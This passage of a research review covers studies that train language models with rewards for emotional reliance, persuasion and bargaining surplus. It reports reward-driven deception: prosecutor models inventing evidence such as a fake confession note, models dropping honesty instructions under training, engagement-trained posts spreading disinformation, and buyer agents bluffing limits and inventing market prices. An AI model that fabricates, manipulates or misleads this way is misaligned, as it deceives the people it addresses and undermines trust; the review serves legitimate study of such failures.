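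Other answers suggest that people's habits had begun to change. At the end, participants rated their agreement that AI was a primary source of emotional support for them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The average was 2.46 among those assigned to emotional use and 1.52 among the others. Both groups firmly disagreed that AI was reducing their time with friends and family, averaging 1.34 and 1.25. One participant wrote that they had cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT at the end of the study.

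### Where people turn next

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often come across emotional support from AI by accident, for example while asking for help with a difficult email. If the experience is good, they are more likely to choose AI the next time they are upset.

Their main evidence comes from the same 981 people as Fang and colleagues' experiment, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

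| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open choice | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Topics were assigned at random, so the group with non-personal topics serves as a comparison. A seasonal effect would probably have changed that group too, but only the other two groups changed. These are stated preferences, though, and people may not act on them.

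The group with personal topics moved furthest towards AI, yet it scored lower on emotional dependence than the group with an open choice. A person may decide that a chatbot is a good listener without being upset when it is unavailable. The shift towards AI may help someone who would otherwise have told nobody, but a person who would have phoned a friend may gradually lose the friendship. Shi and colleagues worry mainly about the second case and want companies to stop using engagement measures to optimize emotional support.

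Neither experiment tested how training a model on distress or mood affects users' dependence on it. Fang and colleagues varied the chatbot's voice, instructions and topics, and Chandra and colleagues varied how people used commercial products. Testing this would require giving one group a model trained to reduce distress and another group the same model before that training. Wang and colleagues have released their trained models, and the original Qwen model is also public. The trial would need to measure relief after each conversation, wellbeing some weeks later, and how people cope when the chatbot is taken away.

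## Persuasion rewarded by change of belief, 2025–2026

Researchers measure belief shift by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot. The questions take only seconds, so experiments on persuasion have involved far more people than those on tutoring or emotional support.

### Sending the reply with the best prediction

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model had instructions to persuade the person of a particular position. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the difference was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

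They also tried to make the models more persuasive. One method was fine-tuning, in which two sizes of Llama 3.1 learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other used a reward model:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict this change from the conversation up to any given point.
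3. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

As with Chai's chatbots, this does not train the persuader, so the reward model can only choose among messages the persuader would have written anyway.

The table lists the effects of the reward model, fine-tuning and prompting separately. A language model with web search checked the claims in the conversations for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

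| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Prompt to argue from facts | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in three tests |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. It added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts vary less, so the reward model has little to choose between. The last row reflects OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, which the researchers couldn't examine.

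Accuracy fell wherever persuasion rose. The number of factual claims probably links the two. Models persuaded more when they made more claims, with each extra claim associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts about housing policy in a few minutes will probably get more of them wrong than one that produces five.

On this account, false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to argue from facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so the experiment barely tested how persuasive a model would be if it made up far more of its claims.

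### Prompted models against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of trials that compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The trials collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters included former world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

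The donation trial used the same charity as PersuasionForGood, Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The trial compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something non-political, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group.

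The researchers in these trials used commercial models and steered them with prompts alone. The paper describes no training on donations or belief shifts, so the results show how persuasive a general-purpose model can be before it is rewarded for persuading. The trials also used text chats, which favor AI. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

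People could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. A reward based on these people's opinions would barely penalize inventing facts, so designers would have to add a penalty. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

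### A prosecutor rewarded for belief in guilt

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with a reward for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. Each case comes with a short background and a fixed list of evidence. The list makes lying much easier to detect than in an open debate, because a judge can check everything the model presents as evidence against it.

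The policy plays the prosecutor and sends three messages. After each one, a larger language model playing a juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward is:

reward = final probability of guilt − starting probability + 0.1 × format score

If a stubborn juror finishes at 0.8, the prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the small bonus for writing in the right format. The formula has no term for whether the defendant did it or whether the evidence exists. The prompt tells the prosecutor to "be honest about what you present", but the formula has no term for honesty either.

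Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. With the stubborn juror, both models reached an average belief shift of 0.86 after training. Qwen3-4B had started at 0.49 and Qwen3-8B at 0.37. The maximum shift is 0.9, so the trained prosecutors almost always left the juror nearly certain of guilt. Invented claims also increased, from about one per case to more than six.

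One of the test cases concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The real evidence includes a constable's testimony that he found the clothes under a bed. After the trained prosecutor's first message, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, explaining that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second message, the prosecutor introduced two items that were not on the list of evidence. The first was a handwritten note from one of the accused: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The second was footage from a surveillance camera in a pub, although the case dates from before the First World War.

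Training against the stubborn juror produced more fabrication than training against the neutral one. By the end of training, nearly every conversation with the stubborn juror contained some fabrication, compared with 73% of those with the neutral juror. This may be because the prosecutor could tell from the stubborn juror's objections what to invent.

Lying was also unusually safe in this simulation. The juror is told that the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", and no defence lawyer asks to see the note. A real jury would hear from the defence, but many real conversations have no opposing party, and the people in the political experiments were poor at spotting false claims even though they had not been told to trust them.

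### Honest arguments also paid

The reward also favoured some honest strategies. Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and labelled 11 of them "misaligned". Four of these distort the facts, such as by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as threatening the juror, impersonating the court or dictating what the juror should believe. The classification is lenient, because the 31 acceptable strategies include appeals to guilt and fear, artificial scarcity and time pressure.

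They then examined 8,800 conversations in which the models had received various instructions about strategy, and measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final belief in guilt, adjusting for case difficulty, prompt and model. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument also had a positive association, as did anchoring, which means setting an early reference point that the listener uses to judge later information.

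These are correlations, and causation could partly run the other way. A prosecutor may be more inclined to say that guilt is over 90% likely once the juror is leaning towards conviction.

The comparison within each GRPO group helps to explain why training moved the models towards dishonest arguments even though honest ones also earn reward. Suppose three rollouts of the same case start with a stubborn juror at 0.1. A muddled argument takes the juror to 0.3, a good honest one to 0.6, and an invented confession to 0.95. Ignoring the format bonus, the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.85, and their mean is about 0.52. The honest argument worked well, but its reward is slightly below the mean, so training discourages it a little. An invented confession can also be used in any case, because it isn't limited by the evidence as an honest argument is.

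Wei and colleagues argue more cautiously that the reward is the same for honest and dishonest success, so training can reinforce whichever successful behaviour the model finds first.

### Whether the prosecutor knew

Wei and colleagues call a false claim deception when the model recognizes that the claim has no support, and hallucination when it does not. To separate the two, they collected invented claims from each model before, during and after training, and asked the models whether those claims were true.

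They asked in two ways. In the direct version, they gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they gave it the whole conversation up to just before the invention, and the judge then interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record.

Three patterns emerged for both models:

- Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the inventions had become more blatant.
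- Models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same false claims.
- Models accepted more false claims when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is hallucination, and that the pressure of the role makes it worse. The answers to direct questions support the first claim. The answers given in role are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer to the judge could be either hallucination or a continuation of the lie the model just told the juror.

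The models' private reasoning doesn't settle the matter. In the case of the stolen clothes, the prosecutor wrote that it needed direct proof and then that it would "now reveal" the note, as though the note were on the list. In another case, a model with explicit rules against lying listed "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its plan, then presented an invented letter from the victim's secretary.

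### Other settings

Models trained only as prosecutors also invented more claims in two other persuasion tasks. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet location. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to change their habits, using five facts about energy levels. The 8-billion-parameter model's invented claims more than doubled in these tasks.

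The habit therefore doesn't depend on courtroom language or on the juror's particular objections. However, the model still has to persuade someone in both new tasks, and the experiment didn't test whether the trained models also lie when summarizing a document or answering a question.

A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, counted all the strategies and fabrications and also played the juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on misaligned strategies in a sample of 30 conversations, but they could already see the verdicts, which tends to raise agreement. The sample came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, so it included no conversations from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most.

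### Instructions, penalties and better detection

Wei and colleagues tried to remove the dishonesty while keeping the persuasion. Their mildest remedy was a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

They also fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations that contained no misaligned strategies. When the conversations came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger commercial model, the reduction was 45.1% for the smaller model but 16.4% for the larger. When each model learned from its own clean conversations, the reductions were 19.2% and 27.2%.

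Neither remedy lasted once the models trained on belief shift alone. They soon returned to the forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still complied somewhat better. The same problem had appeared in the tutors that gave away answers despite their instructions. A prompt or a set of examples affects where training starts, but the reward still determines which conversations get reinforced.

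The judge checked each training conversation for the 11 misaligned strategies, and a penalty reduced the reward by 0.3 for each one the prosecutor had used. The table compares the results after training, which appear to be relative to each model's starting point.

| Training | Misaligned strategies (4B / 8B) | Belief shift (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | up by more than 25% / more than 25% | +76% / +132% |
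| Longer prompt and penalty | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Longer prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

With the penalty, the models still became more persuasive, but by much less. Adding the clean examples gave the best balance, which Wei and colleagues say was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. They believe the examples helped by showing the models effective honest strategies that the models would not have found on their own.

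In the stolen-clothes case, a prosecutor trained this way relied mainly on the constable's testimony and the defendants' false statements. The juror's estimate rose to 0.35 after the first message and 0.82 after the second, high enough to convict without an invented note.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, perhaps partly because of its size. In the earlier example, the honest argument earned 0.5 and the invented confession 0.85. Subtracting 0.3 for false information leaves the confession with 0.55, which is still more than the honest argument earned. A single misaligned strategy still increases the reward whenever it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. An invented confession may well do that in a weak case, but telling the juror what to think probably won't.

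The penalty also applies per strategy rather than per lie, so inventing one item incurs a penalty of 0.3 and inventing more adds nothing. Penalizing each false claim would remove this loophole, but it would depend even more on the judge finding every one.

The last remedy followed from the finding that models often fail to recognize their own fabrications. While training on belief shift, the models also learned to label claims as true or false. The examples included actual fabrications and real evidence, as well as evidence with one detail changed and paraphrased evidence, so that length and style wouldn't reveal the answer. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

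This suggests that the incentive mattered more than the inability to recognize a false claim. A model that can tell the note is fake still gets a higher reward for producing it. The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies without making the models much better at recognizing fabrications. Some doubt remains because the main measure counts only whether a model used false information in a case, so a drop from six fabrications to one would not change it.

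The results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter model and for a different simulated juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Models trained with the penalty also used fewer misaligned strategies in the house and nutrition tasks. None of the prosecutor models has been tested on real people.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) applied similar pressure to single messages instead of dialogues. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. The audience couldn't reply, so the models, unlike the prosecutors, couldn't adapt to objections.

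For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. The simplest method trained the model to imitate the winning message. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The best-known figures come from the paper's abstract:

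- A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The social media figures all come from one trained model, but the sales and election figures each combine results from different ones. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the simple method, which made its pitches only 5.7% more deceptive. The 14.0% increase in deception comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election figures, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

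The increases are also relative to low starting rates. This table gives the results for text feedback in absolute terms. The gain is the trained model's share of the choices when it competed with the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting and model | Gain | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
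| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four more misleading pitches in a test set of about a thousand. In one example, a model described a watch case as "silicone" after training, though the product description hadn't named the material. Nearly three times as many of Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation after training. Llama's posts contained less disinformation than before, even though they had become more popular.

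El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, income and education instead of by a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The strength of the effect evidently depends on the audience.

They also tested the sales pitches on people, which Wei and colleagues didn't do with their prosecutors. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same gain as in simulation. This is good evidence that training on simulated shoppers can produce pitches that appeal to real ones. It doesn't show that misleading claims were responsible for the gain, since they appeared in fewer than 3% of pitches.

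The dishonesty in these experiments is much milder than the prosecutors'. The prosecutors trained by reinforcement learning and had three turns with a listener who named the missing evidence. El and Zou's models learned by imitating the more popular of two drafts and wrote one message. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### Beliefs that change back

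All of these rewards measure agreement at the end of the conversation or message. In the political experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the trials against expert persuaders, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

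The donation effect was no longer detectable either. When people from that trial received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, there was no detectable difference in donations between those who had talked to Claude and those who had talked to a canvasser. The charity kept the original donations, so the immediate effect is a real result for a fundraiser. But a campaign that wants votes in six months would be training on an immediate effect about seven times larger than the one that lasts.

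A reward could instead depend on what people believe months later. This would give no credit for agreement that people soon take back, and it would count against a false claim if they had since learned the truth. But training would be slow and the reward very noisy. Even with 2,782 people, the estimate of AI's lasting effect ranges from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so one person's later answer is almost no evidence of whether a particular conversation worked.

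## Language models trained to capture the bargaining surplus, 2025–2026

An agreed price stays fixed after a conversation ends, whereas a person's opinion may change. In 2026, several groups returned to bargaining, using language models far more fluent than the agents of 2017. Without special training, these models bargain badly. They tend to reveal their limits and give in at the first refusal, and some agree to pay more than their budget. Liu and colleagues used the agreed price to train a buyer that does better.

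### Scoring a purchase

Each negotiation is about one product from an Amazon listing. The buyer knows only its own budget and the seller only its own cost. A deal earns the buyer its share of the surplus:

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

In the cologne negotiation, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, a gap of $32.76. The buyer gets a reward of 0 for paying $56, 26 ÷ 32.76 = 0.79 for paying $30, and 1 for paying the seller's cost.

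The buyer scores 0 if the negotiation ends without a deal. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation stops and the buyer scores −1. Sometimes the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so no price suits both. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $60, even the lowest price the seller may accept, $60, gives the buyer (50 − 60) ÷ 10 = −1, so the buyer scores higher by walking away.

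Under this formula, a buyer that pays its whole budget scores no higher than one that makes no deal, so a buyer about to pay its maximum loses nothing by holding out. Training also did not penalize moving away from the original model's way of talking.

### Low bids, deadlock and recovery

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, against an untrained copy of itself. They divide the 60 training updates into four phases.

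| Updates | Buyer's opening bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall quickly from close to the budget | The buyer captures more of the surplus |
| 12–20 | Very low | Sellers refuse, and the deal rate reaches its lowest point |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | The deal rate recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | About 90% of talks still end in a deal |

At first, almost any reduction in the opening bid raises the buyer's reward, because the buyer starts so near its limit. Eventually, the buyer loses more reward from failed talks than it gains from lower prices. Suppose a very low opening bid leads to a deal 30% of the time and captures 90% of the surplus, while a moderate one leads to a deal 90% of the time and captures 60%. Their average rewards are 0.27 and 0.54. Failed talks hardly corrected the agents of 2017, because their simulated partner rarely walked away.

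Liu and colleagues attribute the buyer's return to low bids in the last phase to its having learned to persuade the seller to lower the price. The high deal rate fits this explanation, but it would also fit a buyer that had learned to time its bids better and whose words made no difference. They add that conversations became longer in this phase, but their breakdown shows that where a deal was possible, length peaked at around update 20 and later settled at a lower level. They don't report a test that sends the same bids without messages, which would separate the effect of the words from that of the bids.

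### Familiar and unfamiliar sellers

The trained buyer then bargained over 128 new products, four times each. It bargained first against the kind of seller it had trained with, and then against GPT-5.4, which it had not trained with.

| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
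| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.106 | 90.6% |

With the seller it was trained against, the trained buyer earned nearly twice as much as GPT-5.4, the best of the models without this training. Its reward fell by almost half when GPT-5.4 was the seller. Part of the drop is because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller; the other buyers in the table also earned less from it. But the trained buyer's deal rate fell by 17 points, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2 as buyers reached about as many deals as before. The trained buyer's habits evidently worked better with the seller from training.

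The figure of 0.408 is doubtful because Liu and colleagues report it as both the average reward and the buyer's average share of the surplus on completed deals. The two should differ, since a quarter of the talks failed and scored 0. If 0.408 is the share, the reward should be about 0.31; if it is the reward, the share should be about 0.54. The trained buyer leads in either case.

Liu and colleagues also gave the training seller more difficult personalities. When the seller pleaded desperately for a better price, the trained buyer's reward was 0.695 and GPT-5.4's was 0.380. They describe the lower scores of general-purpose models as "artificial empathy". That seems a poor explanation for GPT-5.4, whose reward was only slightly higher, at 0.402, with the ordinary seller. When the seller was told to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of talks and its reward fell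 to 0.117.

### "I can go no higher"

After training, the cologne buyer offered $30 when asked for $35 and claimed it could go no higher. In its private note just before that message, it had called $35 "viable" because it was under its $56 budget, and described the $30 bid as a "strong pressure point". These notes are imperfect evidence, but they make it unlikely that the false claim was an honest mistake.

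One can see the claim as an ordinary bluff. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to others. Comment 2 explains that, by the conventions of negotiation, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The rule doesn't apply to shoppers or software, but the comment describes a custom that many hagglers would recognize. The seller was also bluffing when it said it couldn't go below $30, since its cost was $23.24.

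The reward also favoured this false claim. The trained buyer captured 79% of the surplus, while the untrained buyer, which had truthfully stated its maximum, captured none. People customarily tolerate bluffs on the assumption that both sides discount them, but this seller's private note gave the buyer's claimed cap as a reason to accept. An inexperienced person might believe it too.

It is hard to say how much the lie lowered the price. The seller had already named $30 as its lowest price in response to the opening bid of $10, so that bid may account for most of the discount. The bid itself came partly from the buyer's instructions, which included a sample message that pleads a tight budget and offers $10 for an item listed at $15. The trained buyer used nearly the same words and the same $10 for a $70 cologne. The untrained buyer had seen the same sample but opened at $50, so training probably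 led the buyer to use a tactic that was already in its instructions.

The seller had no training on surplus, but an instruction to get the highest price it could was enough to make it bluff. The distinction between instruction and training also matters for Vending-Bench, in which the company Andon Labs has a model run a simulated vending business. In the test of Claude Opus 5 that Andon Labs reported in July 2026, the model was instructed to make a profit. The report is therefore evidence of how the model pursues an assigned goal and doesn't document any training reward for profit.

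Liu and colleagues track the reward, the share of surplus, the opening bid, the deal rate, budget violations and the length of the talks, but not honesty. The two printed dialogues are too few to show how often the trained buyer misstated its limit, or how much of its extra surplus came from doing so. Checking would be fairly easy in this setting, because a program could compare the known budget with every maximum the buyer claims.

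### Invented market prices

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a buyer that invented market prices. At Microsoft Research, they trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including the books-and-hats game, Craigslist haggling and scheduling. Each conversation received one score between 0 and 1 at the end.

On the Craigslist task, a buyer scores 1 for paying its private target price or less and 0 for paying the listing price. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 but paid $275, scoring 0. The trained buyer bid $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190. That earned the full score, so a lower price would have added nothing, whereas the formula that Liu and colleagues used would have given the buyer a reason to keep bargaining.

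Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the Craigslist buyer, because the original model rarely made a low opening bid. Hua and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate example negotiations first. This table shows the average opening bids converted to the prices of the item above.

| Craigslist buyer | Talks opened below the target | Average opening bid |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | $212 |
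| After imitation | 71% | $129 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 78% | $111 |

During the imitation stage, the share of the buyer's messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%, although the buyer had no information about comparable prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the buyer made up some of these references, but they don't report how often. The references spread during imitation, so the outcome reward didn't introduce them, but it also didn't discourage them because it depended only on the final price.

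Comment 2 would ordinarily excuse "I won't pay more than $150" as a statement about the buyer's intentions. "These sell for $150 elsewhere" is a claim about market prices, and a seller who believes it may lower the price for the next buyer as well as this one. Comment 2 also covers estimates of value, but applying it to an invented comparison would be a stretch.

Reinforcement learning then made the buyer firmer. Phrases such as "final offer" appeared in 3% of the buyer's messages before training and afterwards in 13.3% according to the paper's text, or 23% according to its table. These figures count wording, so they don't show how often the buyer would have paid more.

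In the books-and-hats game, the agent became firmer, but the share of talks ending without a deal fell from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5% after reinforcement learning. The untrained model sometimes repeated nearly the same proposal until the other side left. The trained agent learned to reject an offer and propose something else, which the untrained model rarely did. On a separate marketplace task, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or maximum price. After training, almost none did, and the average opening bid fell from 96% of the buyer's maximum to 36%.

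An agent that stops revealing its limit serves its user better without deceiving anyone, but one that invents a market price deceives the other side.

### Adding a penalty for deception

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai and colleagues tried to train models to deceive less by adding a penalty for deception to the task reward. Their measure of deception, belief misalignment, compares what the listener comes to believe with the truth, so it can detect a speaker who misleads using only true statements. A sentence-by-sentence check for lies would miss this. They report that belief misalignment agreed with people's judgments of deception better than the existing measures they tested.

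Their training reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. A buyer could avoid misleading the seller by announcing its budget, so whether a penalty like this is worthwhile for a bargaining agent also depends on how much surplus the agent gives up.

To use the measure in price bargaining, designers would have to choose which beliefs count. Suppose the seller of the cologne first guessed that the buyer could pay $45 and ended up believing that the limit was $30. The buyer's actual limit was $56, so its messages took the seller further from the truth. A penalty on this change would discourage the bluff without punishing a buyer that merely keeps its budget private. That buyer would leave the seller's guess at $45, which is also wrong, but it wouldn't have caused the error.

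Designers who accept ordinary bluffing could leave the buyer's limit out of the measure but still include facts such as other shops' prices, so that the penalty applies to invented comparisons.

### What a refusal is worth

Liu and colleagues gave a refusal 0 and an over-budget bid −1, so their buyer had a clear reason to walk away from a bad deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a reward without this distinction:

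reward = share of surplus + 0.5 × (valid format + working commands + consistent offers)

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The share of surplus is 0 both when there is no deal and when the model agrees to a deal that loses money, so a seller whose cost is $100 gets the same outcome reward for accepting an offer of $90 as for refusing it. The term for consistent offers penalizes a model for accepting worse terms than it had already rejected, but a seller can accept a losing offer without having rejected a better one.

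Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to negotiate in two stages. They first imitated negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and then were trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, but reinforcement learning largely reversed this.

The reversal is clearest when the smaller model is the seller in talks where no price could suit both sides. Against GPT-4.1, it agreed to sell at a loss in 4% of these talks before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it hadn't trained with, the figures were 4%, 0.25% and 6.5%. Each condition had 400 talks, so sales at a loss to o3-mini rose from 1 after imitation to 26 after reinforcement learning. The larger seller's rate never rose above 0.25%, even though it had the same reward. Model size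 may explain the difference, but the larger model also had different training settings.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the reward pushed the models towards closing deals at the expense of good terms. A closed deal can earn a share of the surplus, while a refusal never does. For the larger model as a seller, however, closing more deals was a sensible response. These are its results against GPT-4.1 when a good deal was possible:

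| 14-billion-parameter seller | Talks ending in a deal | Share of surplus on deals | Average share over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | about 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | at most 68% | at most 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | about 40% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The "at most" figures use the highest share that any imitation-trained seller achieved in any price range. Imitation training had made this seller so selective that it earned less overall, and reinforcement learning corrected that.

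The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain. After imitation it reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in 69.8% of talks and captured 40.8% of the surplus on those deals, or about 28% over all talks. After reinforcement learning its share on completed deals fell to 20.4%, so even a deal in every talk would have left its overall average below 28%. A preference for closing deals therefore doesn't explain the drop. The other three reward terms may have contributed. Together they are worth up to 1.5 points, compared with 1 for surplus, and a buyer that accepts quickly has fewer chances to contradict itself.

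A score of 0 for failure doesn't always make an agent too eager to agree. Hua and colleagues' scheduling agent also gets 0 if nobody books a meeting, and 0 for the possible slot that suits its user least. A model trained on the marketplace task, used as a stand-in for the agent before scheduling training, booked a meeting in 92% of conversations and scored 0 in 63% of all conversations. The trained scheduling agent booked a meeting in only 74% but scored 0 in 35%. Excluding the zeros from conversations without a meeting, the share of all conversations that ended with the worst slot fell from about 55% to 9%. With several slots available, the agent could turn one down and still get a better one, but it had much less to gain from refusing when no good deal existed.

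The other party can also end up with a bad deal. Before their training experiments, Bergemann and colleagues tested five commercial and open models against one another. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer and no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of 200 talks. o3 almost never accepted a loss. Liu and colleagues' software prevents their seller from selling at a loss, but a real seller may have no such protection.

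### Competing for the same customer

All of these agents bargained one to one, with no other buyer or seller to turn to. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, by de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), tests what happens to a strategy when rivals are present. It simulates a freight market in which shippers and the carriers who want to move their goods exchange prices over up to 12 turns.

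Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead, with shippers preferring low prices and carriers high ones. If one carrier agrees on $1,050 and another on $1,000, the shipper chooses the cheaper one. The first carrier earns nothing from a deal that would have counted as a success in a one-to-one negotiation.

Nine kinds of negotiating program took part, including ones based on hand-written rules, search, imitation and reinforcement learning. One program was trained only on isolated negotiations, with a reward based on how close the price came to its target. It isn't a language model, so its results can show a weakness in the training setup but not how a language model would negotiate.

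As a carrier, the program beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, and was in a three-way statistical tie for first place when there were nine shippers and nine carriers. But when there were only seven shippers for nine carriers, the share of negotiations in which it found a match fell from 62% to 16%. The shortage alone doesn't explain a rate that low, since seven shippers can provide work for seven of the nine carriers, or 78%. The program had practiced in isolated negotiations, so it had never encountered a shipper who might prefer another carrier.

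Training with rivals fixed this problem but didn't produce a clearly better negotiator. A second reinforcement-learning program, trained this way, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition, but as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the low earnings to a technical error that gave the program different input values in the tournament than in training. The comparison therefore can't show how much training against rivals would help.

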